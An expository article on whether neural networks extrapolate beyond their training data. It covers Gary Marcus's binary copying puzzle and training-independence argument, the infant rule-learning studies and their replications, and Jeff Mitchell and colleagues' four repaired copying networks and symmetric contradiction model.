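# Whether neural networks can learn the global structure of a task from few examples: the extrapolation arguments of Marcus and Mitchell

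## The question and the terms it is asked in

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. A training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match the examples. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have long disputed how such programs behave on cases unlike any in their training. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that networks predict well among their training examples and fail outside them. In 2018 the computational linguist Jeff Mitchell and three colleagues replied that a network can succeed outside its examples when it captures structure that holds across the whole task, but that standard training often misses this structure. Melanie Mitchell, a different researcher, argues that networks lack the human ability to form an abstraction from a few examples.

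Much of the argument goes back to a puzzle small enough to solve by eye. Each input is a five-digit binary number, written with only 0s and 1s.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 00010 | 00010 |
| 00110 | 00110 |
| 01100 | 01100 |
| 10100 | 10100 |
| 11110 | 11110 |
| 11111 | ? |

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) contains fifteen complete pairs of this kind, all of them even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When Marcus informally asked adults what output goes with 11111, the odd number 31, they consistently answered 11111. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) gave people a later version of the puzzle with four examples of four digits each, and they still tended to copy the odd number.

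In *Extrapolation in NLP* (natural language processing), Jeff Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) trained a simple one-layer network to copy the sixteen even numbers from 0 to 30. The network had no built-in structure for copying and no earlier training. Its mean squared error, a measure of the gap between its outputs and the right ones, was below 0.00001 on the even numbers and 0.99 on the odd ones. Marcus's own networks had failed in the same way. He recalled in *Deep Learning* (2018) that they would answer 14 when given 15.

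That answer is defensible, because "copy the first four digits and write 0" fits every example as well as "copy all five" does. People and the network are given the same examples but arrive at different rules.

### How a network learns

A network is a function with adjustable parts. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and a set of weights determines which output goes with which input. In the simplest case, which Marcus (2003) describes in an earlier chapter of the same book, the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

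$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_j$ is the $j$-th output and $w_{ji}$ is the weight that joins them. A five-digit copying network has 25 weights. It copies perfectly if the five weights that join an input to the output in the same position are 1 and the other twenty are 0. Larger networks have hidden layers of units between input and output and apply a nonlinear function to each sum, which lets them compute far more than weighted sums.

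Training usually begins from random weights. The network produces outputs for the training examples, and a formula, the loss $L$, measures how wrong they are. The back-propagation algorithm then works out how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

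The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Gradient training consists of repeating this step many times. In the copying puzzle, the last input is 0 in every training example, so its weights have no effect on the loss and never change. A frozen feature is an input like this one, which has the same value in every training example and a different value in the test.

Researchers judge a trained network on test data, examples they kept out of training. Usually the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and resemble them closely. The computer scientist Percy Liang said at a 2018 workshop that under those conditions "any expressive model with enough data will do the job", according to Ana Marasović's article in The Gradient, *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*. He argued that when the test examples differ in kind from the training examples,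 somebody has to design a more correct model.

Design here mostly means architecture, the pattern in which the weights connect a network's units. Most experiments in this dispute use one of four general designs, and a standard architecture is one of these four with no part made for the task. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with a separate weight for each connection. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the input, so it performs the same computation at every position. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, applying the same weights at each step and carrying a running summary forward. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each position in a sequence can draw on information from the others. *Deep convolutional tensor network* (2020) notes that a transformer processes every token (a word or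 piece of a word) with the same learned functions.

Weight sharing means using the same learned numbers at several places, which a fully connected layer does not do. According to *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024), a dissertation on efficiency in deep learning, such a layer needs far more examples than a convolutional one because it must learn each visual feature separately at each position. Convolution builds in a symmetry, which is a change to the input that alters the right answer in a known way or not at all, such as moving a digit to another position.

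The form of the input also matters. Many language experiments use one-hot encoding, which gives each symbol its own input unit. "Rose" switches on one unit and "tulip" another, so in the input "rose" is no more similar to "tulip" than to "seven". The network has to learn any similarity between the words during training.

Training can also happen in stages, beginning with pretraining on other data, usually a great deal of it. Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that a large language model starts as a transformer that learns to predict the next word across vast collections of text, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. After pretraining, a model may need only a handful of in-domain examples, which are examples drawn from the task itself, and it may not need to change its weights. In in-context learning, a user places the examples in the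 model's input, and the model learns the task from them. If someone types Marcus's fifteen pairs into a chatbot, its answer will depend only in small part on those pairs, because its pretraining text will have contained many kinds of copying.

### A line and a curve through the same points

The choice between rules that fit equally well also arises on graph paper. Take four points at which input and output are equal: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The straight line $y = x$ passes through all of them. So does the wiggly curve

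$$y = x + 0.1\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

because the added term is zero at each of the four inputs. Between the points it hardly matters which one a learner picks. At 2.5 the line gives 2.5 and the curve about 2.56. At 10 the line gives 10 and the curve gives 312.4.

Interpolation is prediction for inputs that lie among the training examples, like 2.5 here. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region that the examples cover, like 10. That region is obvious on a single axis, but for inputs with many digits or pixels it needs to be defined. Marcus uses the region of possible inputs that the training examples span, which he calls the training space. In the copying puzzle, every even number lies inside the training space, including those absent from the training examples, and every odd number lies outside it.

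A learner has a local fit when it matches each training example and its near neighbours but nothing constrains its answers further away. A freehand curve through the four points is a local fit, because redrawing the stretch between 1 and 2 does not change the stretch between 3 and 4. Global structure is a regularity that links distant parts of the input space, so that what a learner picks up in one part determines the answer in another. For example, two points determine a straight line, including its output when the input is a million.

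A model can have a global structure that is wrong for the task. The wiggly curve is a polynomial, which Jeff Mitchell and colleagues class as a non-local model because distant points all affect the same few coefficients. If the true function is a straight line, the curve extrapolates to 312.4, and the four examples give no sign of the error.

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a learner needs something besides the data to choose between them. Whatever makes it prefer one rule is called its inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, credit the idea to a 1980 work by Tom Mitchell, a third Mitchell, who has no part in this dispute. Their example is ordinary line fitting, which considers only straight lines and so assumes in advance that a line plus some noise explains the data.

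A bias can be gentler than that. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, lets the learner use a polynomial of high order, with a coefficient $w_j$ for each power $x^j$, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^{\,j}\,w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Because $\gamma^{\,j}$ grows with $j$, high powers carry a larger penalty than low ones. Given points on a straight line, the learner fits the line, but it can still fit a curve if later data require one. Convolution, by comparison, is a hard bias. Wilson describes it as a fully connected network with some weights removed and others forced to be equal.

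Marcus accepted from the start that every learner has a bias. Someone who sees 2 go to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8 will expect 7 to go to 7, but a rule that subtracts 1 only from odd numbers also fits these examples and gives 6. In 1998 he objected that the networks then popular in cognitive science had a bias unlike the human one.

### The three researchers

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, according to Lawfare's *Gary Marcus* page. In 1998 he argued against a theory of the mind. Some psychologists hoped to explain language and reasoning with networks alone, without rules over variables, which are placeholders like $x$ in $f(x) = x$ that can stand for any item. Marcus held that people do have such rules. Twenty years later he applied the same argument to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, and proposed keeping it as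 "one tool among many". In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he summarized the argument: "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function." On this view, a network can reproduce the right values for familiar inputs without having the rule that generates them.

Jeff Mitchell is an assistant professor of computer science and AI. His University of Sussex profile, *Dr Jeff Mitchell*, gives his main interest as how people and machines use limited training data to handle new inputs. He partly agrees with Marcus. The 2018 paper calls the even-odd task "surprisingly easy to solve" with a network, which rebuts the claim that networks cannot extrapolate. But it also calls the underlying problem "endemic throughout machine learning", which is close to what Marcus had been saying. A later result also gives Marcus some support. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks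 Learn Curiously*, Jeff Mitchell and Bowers (2020) found that recurrent networks with no built-in linguistic bias learn to match nouns with verbs in number, as people do, but also learn to do so in sentence structures that no human language has. Matching human behaviour on real sentences was therefore weak evidence that the networks shared human preferences about rules.

Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Her website lists abstraction, analogy-making and reasoning, in people and machines, as her particular interests. She worked with Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a computer model of analogy-making. In a 2026 essay, she credits current AI with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but says these systems still "struggle with tasks that differ sufficiently from their training data". Her argument relies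 less on the mechanics of back-propagation than Marcus's does. She asks whether a system that passes a test has the ability the test was meant to measure, and points out how a child's active exploration differs from predicting text.

### Four questions that the dispute mixes

These three often answer different questions: whether an architecture can represent a rule, whether training finds it, how many examples that takes, and where the helpful structure came from. An answer to one settles little about the others.

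A network can represent the solution to the copying puzzle, since anyone can write down the 25 weights that copy every five-digit number. Marcus said in 1998 that his argument was "about learning, not representation". He contrasted it with a 1969 argument by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that the simplest networks could not represent "exclusive or", the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Theorems that some network can approximate any given function therefore don't refute his argument, because they prove that suitable weights exist without showing whether training will find them.

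Whether training finds the rule depends on the architecture, the encoding of the inputs, the loss and the training algorithm. A failed experiment is evidence against the particular combination tested. Marcus accordingly limited his 1998 claim to networks that train each connection independently of the others, but the shorthand "neural networks cannot extrapolate" is much better known than that limit.

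Learning from few examples is a separate problem from extrapolating. A learner could need few examples and still fail outside the training space, or extrapolate well after enormous training. Marcus illustrates the first problem with the word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A reader needs that definition and perhaps one example to know who has a schmister. By contrast, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned about a thousand categories from roughly a million images. But more data of the same kind would not help the plain network in the copying puzzle, because training on more even numbers never changes the weights on the last digit.

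The designer may have built in the structure, earlier training may have supplied it, or the network may have learned it from the task's own data. A convolutional network solves the copying puzzle because its designer assumed that every position works alike. Marcus grants that convolution solves problems of this class but denies that it is a general remedy. The designer can also build in structure through the encoding. If one input unit represents the whole number, instead of one unit per digit, a network with a single weight learns to copy from very few examples, as Marcus points out, but it can do hardly anything except multiply by a constant.

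The adults who answered 11111 had spent years copying things before they saw Marcus's fifteen pairs, so their success does not show what people can learn from fifteen examples alone. Marcus anticipated this objection in 1998. He first trained a network to copy odd numbers, then trained it to reverse the order of the digits in even numbers only. The network still failed to reverse the odd numbers.

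## Marcus's experiment and the argument he draws from it

The five-digit puzzle is a small version of Marcus's 1998 experiment. His simulations used ten-digit binary numbers and a fully connected network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. Neither its design nor any earlier training helped it copy. In one condition he trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, and it learned to copy them. In the other he trained it only on the 512 even numbers. Given ten 1s, this second network output nine 1s and a 0. Marcus varied the step size, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, but the network still did not copy odd numbers.

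The network had seen half of all possible inputs, but never one with a 1 in the last position. Marcus defines the training space in a way that accounts for such gaps. He treats each input as a list of features with two possible values each. An input lies inside the training space if every one of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. Suppose the training inputs are 101 and 011. Then 111 lies inside the training space, because each position has held a 1, but 110 lies outside it, because the last digit was never 0. The encoding matters as much as the examples do. With one-hot encoding, every new word lies outside the training space.

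### Why the last digit never learns

The failure is easiest to follow in the one-layer network for five-digit numbers, with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ji}$ and outputs $y_j$ as before. Let $t_j$ be the right value for output $j$. The squared error on one example is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (t_j - y_j)^2$$

and one step of gradient training changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta\,(t_j - y_j)\,x_i$$

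The change in a weight is the step size times the error at the output times the value of the input. The last input, $x_5$, is the frozen feature. It is always 0 in training, so the five weights leading out of it keep their random starting values, $r_1$ to $r_5$.

The other twenty weights do learn. The first four outputs come to copy the first four inputs. The last output has a target of 0 on every example, so training drives its weights from the first four inputs to 0. With enough training on the even numbers, the weights approach

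$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&r_1\\ 0&1&0&0&r_2\\ 0&0&1&0&r_3\\ 0&0&0&1&r_4\\ 0&0&0&0&r_5 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each row belongs to an output and each column to an input. Now give the network 00011, the number 3. The last two inputs are 1, so the outputs are the sums of the last two columns: $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$, $1 + r_4$ and $r_5$. If the starting weights were small, this is very nearly 00010, and the network has answered 2. Added up over the five digits, the squared error is close to 1, in line with the 0.99 that Jeff Mitchell and colleagues measured on odd numbers.

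To copy the last digit, the network needs $r_5$ to be 1 and the other four to be 0. If the training set also contained just one odd number, such as 00001, the same equation would move the last column to the right values, and the network would copy all 32 numbers. A person can infer how to copy the fifth digit from the first four, but this network needs training examples in which the fifth digit varies at least once.

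### Training independence

Marcus called the general property training independence, and it has two halves. One is that an input unit with the value 0 leaves its own weights unchanged, whatever happens to the weights of its neighbours. The other concerns outputs. In his networks, which pass each output through an S-shaped function, the weight from unit $a$ to output $j$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ja} = \eta\,(t_j - y_j)\,y_j\,(1 - y_j)\,h_a$$

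where $h_a$ is the activity of unit $a$. The formula contains nothing about any other output's target or activity. What the network learns about copying the fourth digit therefore never reaches the weights that feed the fifth output.

A hidden layer complicates this a little, because errors at all the outputs affect the weights into the hidden units. But the last output still has its own weights from those units, and training on even numbers only adjusts them to keep that output off. The reversal experiment failed for a similar reason. An even number written backwards begins with 0, so a network trained to reverse only even numbers learns to keep its first output off, even if it was first trained to copy both odd and even numbers.

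The same thing happens with words. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network with 13 input units, 40 hidden units and 13 output units on one-hot encoded sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then gave it "a blicket is a", which contained the new word "blicket". People tend to complete the sentence with "blicket". Depending on its random starting weights, the network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes made no strong prediction. It also failed after training on sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket", which made the word familiar but never put it in the "is a" pattern. By Marcus's reasoning, training on 999 different words in that pattern would not help the network with the thousandth.

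Such networks do generalise in other ways. After training on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan" and the same sentences about Bill, a network presented with "John blickets" predicted both Mary and Susan, with activations of about 0.70. Marcus then trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, and its prediction of Mary steadily weakened. A person who hears that sentence does not become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". The two output units had behaved alike because their training had been alike, not because the network had learned where nouns go, and their activations diverged once the training differed.

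### The infant study and its replications

A stronger comparison needs people with less practice at copying than adults. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported in *Science* that seven-month-old infants could learn a simple pattern of syllables and recognise it in new syllables. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes the first experiment, in which one group of infants heard ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and another heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". Each group heard 16 different sentences three times, which took about two minutes. In the test, all the infants heard sentences of both kinds made from new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers timed how long they looked towards the source of the sound.

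| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, stricter choice of sounds | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment corrected a flaw in the first, where infants could have followed a pattern of voiced and unvoiced consonants. In the third, both syllable patterns contained an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing that a syllable repeated.

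Marcus's team gave the task to a simple recurrent network, which learned to predict the next syllable in the familiar sentences but did poorly on the new ones. Each new syllable had its own untrained unit, as "blicket" did. The team concluded that infants extract rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

The evidence for this result is now much weaker. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) closely repeated the study with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It was a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the plan for the study. It found no effect of the pattern, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong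 evidence that there was no effect. Analysed separately, 30 of the 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning. *Brief Report* retested 86 of these infants six months later and also found no evidence of rule learning.

A null result in looking times does not prove that infants lack the ability, since they might recognise a pattern without looking longer at its violation. But the original evidence also consisted of looking times. The successful studies had already produced an odd result. According to *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, infants of the same age learned the patterns from syllables but failed to learn them from tones, musical notes or animal sounds. If a rule applies to whatever fills its variables, the type of sound should not matter so much.

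### From the failure to a theory of mind

In 1998 Marcus set out his argument step by step. In shortened form, it runs:

1. People extend many general relations to arbitrary new items.
2. To do the same, the networks then popular in cognitive science would have to generalise outside their training space.
3. Those networks cannot do that, because of training independence.
4. They therefore cannot explain how people extend such relations.

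Marcus has in mind relations that hold for every member of a class and give each input its own output. Copying is one example, and inheriting a surname is another. The child of Mr. Jones is a Jones, and the child of a Mr. Bfltspk, whom nobody has met before, is a Bfltspk. A network can often deal with a new input by assigning it to a familiar category, but that does not help here because the correct output is also new.

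The first premise would have support even without the infant study. Marcus cites a 1993 study by Tomasello and Olguin, in which children under 23 months heard a made-up noun only as the subject of sentences and went on to use it as an object. He also cites experiments from 1997 in which adults extended linear, quadratic and exponential functions beyond the range they had practised, while a network trained on the same task did not. In his letter puzzle, W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H. Most readers can then work out what happens to S O C, although none of those letters appears in either example. Earlier experience may explain this success, as it may for the adults who answered 11111.

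The second premise depends on the encoding. If a handful of shared features described every word, a new word might have no untrained features. Marcus replies that some new items will always contain a new feature, and that sharing features can make different answers indistinguishable. Suppose a network answers questions about a family by switching on features, with Arthur as features 1 and 2, Victoria as 3 and 4, Penny as 1 and 3, and Mike as 2 and 4. The network would switch on the same four features for "Arthur and Victoria" as for "Penny and Mike".

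Marcus concludes that certain networks fail, and he also proposes that the mind contains variables and operations that work on whatever a variable currently holds. A simple computer chip has such an operation. Its copy instruction handles 11111111 correctly even if the chip has never processed a number ending in 1, because the instruction doesn't depend on past cases. He argues that people must have something similar from birth, since back-propagation finds correlations between features and never between variables. His argument depends on the lack of a workable alternative, and he says that networks offer none "at least for now".

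The third premise covers any model that trains each weight independently of the rest. In 1998 that included the fully connected and simple recurrent networks used in cognitive science, trained with back-propagation or most of its variants. Marcus did not extend the premise to all networks. He named several designs from the 1990s with explicit variables and agreed that they generalise outside the training space.

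Marcus was less willing to count such designs against his theory. Critics of his early drafts suggested a network with one input unit and one output unit that would slide along the number and copy one digit at a time. Marcus accepted that it would copy odd numbers, but called it "essentially an implementation of a patently symbolic algorithm". A convolutional network works in much the same way, so his verdict on it would presumably be the same. If solving the puzzle is enough to make a network count as a symbolic system, no network can refute the claim that minds need symbols. The narrower claim can still be tested, and it holds up for plain networks. After training on even numbers, they do not copy odd ones correctly unless someone adds structure to the network or at least one odd number to the training examples.

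### The 1999 replies

The infant study drew quick replies from researchers who thought networks could do the task. Two of them, James McClelland and David Plaut, agreed that a rule-learning system could explain the results, and that a network generalises to a new item only if the item activates some of the same units as the training items did. Marcus said he had made almost exactly this point himself. Unlike Marcus, McClelland and Plaut argued that the overlap need not be in the raw input, because networks learn internal representations, and two inputs with nothing in common can activate the same hidden units after training. Infants might also hear syllables as louder or softer than their neighbours, or might register directly whether a sound repeats the previous one. Statistics over "same" and "different" would then be enough to tell AAB from ABB.

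This is a gap in the argument, but the copying puzzle remains. The last digit is always 0 in the puzzle's examples, so they can't teach the hidden units to treat it like the other digits. The overlap has to come from earlier experience or from the way the system encodes its inputs. Marcus had tried pretraining in 1998, but with only one copying task and one set of sentences, which is weak evidence that nothing an infant hears in seven months could provide the overlap.

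Jeffrey Elman, who had invented the simple recurrent network, and Mark Seidenberg gave a network this kind of experience in a simulation. The network first learned to detect repeated syllables from a training signal that marked the right answers, and could then sort new syllable sequences by their pattern. Marcus objected that they had hidden the rule in the simulation. They answered in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’* (1999) that feedback does not turn a network into a rule, and that their network relied on similarities between stimuli that a rule would ignore. They added that the model was not meant to explain how babies acquire this information. Marcus granted in his reply that the network itself contained no rule, but said that the training signal did, because it came on whenever two syllables matched, whatever the syllables were.

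The network did learn to tell new sequences apart, which Marcus's own simulation had not managed. But it learned about sameness from labels that somebody had to produce, and infants get no such labels. Vilcu and Hadley, in *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*, also disputed Elman's conclusion that these networks generalise to new syllables as the infants did.

In another reply, Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used no labels. They took an existing network that had learned to find word boundaries in speech addressed to children, and gave it the infants' sentences without changing its design. It found the words in the unfamiliar pattern 80% of the time, against 75% for the familiar one, which they thought might explain why infants attended to the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus answered that nobody had shown the difference to be statistically significant or repeated the result.

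Michiro Negishi instead changed the encoding to describe each syllable with continuous numbers, such as vowel height, and his network made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus replied that a unit that can hold any number is already a kind of variable. Alhama and Zuidema find this unconvincing for a simple recurrent network, because its hidden layer distorts the number and so can't copy it directly.

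Twenty years after the study, they judged the debate "still not settled". They found that researchers had tested their models against different standards, and that some models that supposedly matched the infants did not clearly succeed at the task. They also found the rule account incomplete, because it describes the rule an infant would end up with, such as "the first syllable equals the third", but not how the infant arrives at that rule rather than another. Their review appeared before the large replications, and much of this modelling may have been an attempt to explain an effect that does not exist.

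### The case for hybrid systems

Marcus developed the argument at length in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. He argued that besides rules over variables, minds need structured representations, such as a sentence broken into nested parts, and records that track individual people and objects as they change.

When he turned to deep learning in 2018, Marcus kept the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation but applied it to many more kinds of systems. Most deep networks of the time used convolution, which the 1998 equations do not cover, so he relied on examples of failure instead. He described a system that had learned the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. He also cited Robin Jia and Percy Liang's tests of sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage of text. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the passage cut their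 average accuracy from 75% to 36%. These failures are worth taking seriously, but no proof connects them to training independence. They show that particular systems had learned something narrower than their scores suggested, and a different design or more varied training might fix this.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) returned to the copying puzzle, now with four training pairs of four digits. He again limited his claim, writing that "some neural network architectures" fail the puzzle and that anyone could devise a fix for this one case. He argued more broadly that operations over variables are the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. Such operations let a spreadsheet formula work on numbers that nobody has typed before.

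He also acknowledged the main weakness of that solution. Operations over variables do not explain learning, and a programmer has to write them. Neural networks learn well from large amounts of data but do not reliably produce rules that hold everywhere, so he proposed hybrid systems that combine networks with operations over variables. The idea goes back to his work with Steven Pinker on the English past tense. In their account, a rule adds "-ed" to any verb, and a network-like memory stores exceptions such as "sang".

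Marcus offered several working hybrids as evidence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, and it plays worse without the search. Google Search used language networks with a hand-organised database of facts. These systems show that the combination is useful, but programmers supplied AlphaGo's search procedure, so AlphaGo is not an example of a machine discovering a rule from a few cases. Marcus's closest example to the copying puzzle is a hybrid by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette. It could learn fizz-buzz, a counting game in which players replace multiples of three and five with words, which a plain multilayer network had failed to learn.

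## Jeff Mitchell and colleagues: global structure as the way to extrapolate

In a short paper for a workshop in New Orleans in June 2018, Jeff Mitchell and colleagues solved the copying puzzle from Marcus's essay of that year in four ways. Many readers of the essay had ridiculed the puzzle and doubted that it was relevant to real machine learning, but the paper used two language tasks to argue that the same difficulty occurs throughout the field. Mitchell and colleagues argue that models often extrapolate more easily if they capture global structure than if they only maximise their local fit to the training data.

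### The comet and the epicycles

Their main example of successful extrapolation comes from astronomy. Before Newton, astronomers described each planet's path with its own set of circles, including small circles, called epicycles, that ride on larger ones. With enough observations and enough circles, they could match a path as closely as they liked. But the circles for Mars gave no information about Jupiter, or about a body nobody had tracked yet. Newton's law of gravity has the same form for every body. In 1705 Edmond Halley used it to show that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object, and predicted its return for 1758. The comet's orbital period was at least twice as long as any Newton had known.

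The date alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who noticed the gaps of 76 and 75 years could have guessed it without physics. The comet's late arrival is better evidence, because no one could have predicted it from past intervals. The pull of Jupiter and Saturn delayed the comet by 618 days, and three French mathematicians calculated this delay from Newton's law before the comet came back, with an error of about a month.

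The plain copying network has separate weights for each digit, so what it learns about one digit doesn't help it with another. Older astronomy similarly used separate circles for each planet. Newton found a single law for all the planets, and researchers have since trained transformers on planetary orbits to see whether a network would find it too.

### At right angles to the training data

Jeff Mitchell and colleagues also describe the puzzle geometrically. Each five-digit number is a point in a five-dimensional space, with one dimension per digit. All sixteen even numbers lie in a flat, four-dimensional part of this space, where the last coordinate is 0. Going from 00010 to 00011 means leaving that part at a right angle. The training examples don't constrain the output in that direction, so the problem has no unique solution, which may be why so many people dismissed it.

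The usual ways of improving generalisation do not help. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, pulls the copying network's five untrained weights towards 0. Copying needs one of them to be 1, so the network becomes more likely to answer 00010 when given 00011. Dropout switches units off at random during training, which makes no difference to an input that is always off.

Jeff Mitchell and colleagues argue that this situation is common, because real training data usually cover only a thin slice of the possible inputs. Their diagram shows the data as a curve. Near any one point, the examples vary only along the curve, but further on, where it bends, they also vary in the other direction. A model can make predictions off the curve by applying what it learned at the bend, but not by relying on near neighbours, however smoothly it fits them.

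The copying puzzle is harder than the diagram suggests. The even numbers lie in a flat region, and they all have the same last digit. A learner can apply what it learns about the other four digits to the last one only if it treats all five as the same kind of thing, and the examples do not require it to.

### Four repairs of the copying network

The experiment compared a plain single-layer perceptron (SLP) with four altered versions. All five networks are linear and have no hidden layer. Each was trained for 1,000 passes through the sixteen even numbers and tested on the sixteen odd numbers. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths.

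| Network | What the designers changed | Error on even numbers | Error on odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLP | Nothing | 8.12 | 990,000 |
| FLIP | Swapped the codes for 0 and 1 | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| ORTHO | Required an orthogonal weight matrix | 127 | 40.9 |
| CONV | Used the same weights at every position | 171 | 32.0 |
| PROJ | Turned the five digits into one number | 5.15 | 8.07 |

All four repairs work almost perfectly, so Jeff Mitchell and colleagues judged them by what else each one could handle.

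In FLIP, a digit 1 enters the network as the number 0, and a digit 0 enters as the number 1. Even numbers end in 0, so the last input is now always on and training adjusts its weights. The target for the last output is now always 1:

$$y_5 = w_{51}x_1 + w_{52}x_2 + w_{53}x_3 + w_{54}x_4 + w_{55}\cdot 1$$

The first four inputs run through all sixteen combinations while the target stays at 1. The only weights that fit every example are 0 for the first four inputs and 1 for $w_{55}$. By the same reasoning, the weights from the last input to the other four outputs must be 0. For an odd number, the last input is 0, so the last output is also 0, which is the new code for the digit 1.

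Jeff Mitchell and colleagues call FLIP "at best a cheap hack" because it works only if a single digit is frozen. If two digits were frozen, both inputs would be 1 in every example, so the data would determine only the sum of their weights, not each weight. FLIP also depends on which value is frozen. By the same arithmetic, the plain network without constant terms would need no fix if it were trained on odd numbers and tested on even ones.

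ORTHO keeps the ordinary code but requires the weight matrix to be orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Training on even numbers determines the first four columns, each of which has a single non-zero entry. In five dimensions, only one line is perpendicular to all four, so the last column must be $(0,0,0,0,1)$ or $(0,0,0,0,-1)$. The network takes the absolute value of each output, which removes any minus sign. Jeff Mitchell and colleagues think this repair reflects a sensible principle, that everything in the input should end up in the output. But it also fails if two digits are frozen, because a matrix that swaps those digits is also orthogonal.

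CONV is a convolutional network, which applies one set of five weights at every position. With the weights centred on the output's own position, and digits beyond either end counted as 0, each output is

$$y_j = \sum_{k=-2}^{2} c_k\,x_{j+k}$$

To copy, the network needs $c_0$ to be 1 and the other four weights to be 0. Learning to copy the fourth digit sets $c_0$, and the network uses the same $c_0$ for the fifth. In principle, the single training input 00100 would be enough, because the five outputs are then the five weights in reverse order, and the right answer determines them all. This network cannot learn the rival rule, "copy the first four digits and write 0", because no setting of the shared weights produces it. CONV also works on numbers of any length, and it can learn to multiply by a power of 2, which moves every digit the same number of places.

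PROJ multiplies each binary digit by its place value (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and adds the results to get the ordinary value of the number. The network then has only one weight to learn. It can copy numbers of any size and learn other linear functions, so Jeff Mitchell and colleagues think PROJ is probably the only sensible solution in practice. They also say it "cheats", because it avoids the difficulty that made the puzzle interesting. On a number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network only has to interpolate. This fits the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's reply to Marcus that apparent extrapolation is always interpolation in a suitable representation.

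PROJ also requires the network to be linear. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports an experiment in which networks with three hidden layers learned to copy single numbers between −5 and 5. When the networks were tested on numbers between −20 and 20, their errors rose steeply outside the training range, and the most strongly non-linear networks had the largest errors.

### Contradictions in reverse

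The next experiment tested a working language system for the same weakness. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset has about 550,000 training pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A system must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Contradiction is symmetrical, so if "Socrates is mortal" contradicts "Socrates is not mortal", the second sentence also contradicts the first.

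The Decomposable Attention Model, or DAM, turns the two sentences into lists of numbers, $v_p$ for the premise and $v_h$ for the hypothesis, and feeds them in that order to a learned function $t$. It has to learn from the data that order makes no difference to a contradiction. Jeff Mitchell and colleagues built a second version, S-DAM, which first decides whether there is a contradiction, using the sum

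$$t(v_p; v_h) + t(v_h; v_p)$$

Swapping the sentences does not change the sum. If S-DAM finds no contradiction, it uses their original order to choose between entailment and neutral, because entailment is not symmetric.

| Model | Contradictions | The same contradictions, reversed | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 85.94% | 78.13% | 86.71% |
| S-DAM | 85.69% | 85.20% | 85.95% |

Reversing the contradictions lowers DAM's score by almost eight percentage points and S-DAM's by half a point. S-DAM's small drop may come from cases in which its prediction is uncertain. If it gives contradiction a probability of 40%, for example, it predicts contradiction when the other two labels get 30% each, but not when one of them gets 50%, and that split can change with the order of the sentences. S-DAM does slightly worse than DAM on the ordinary test set, so a developer who looked only at that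 score would choose DAM.

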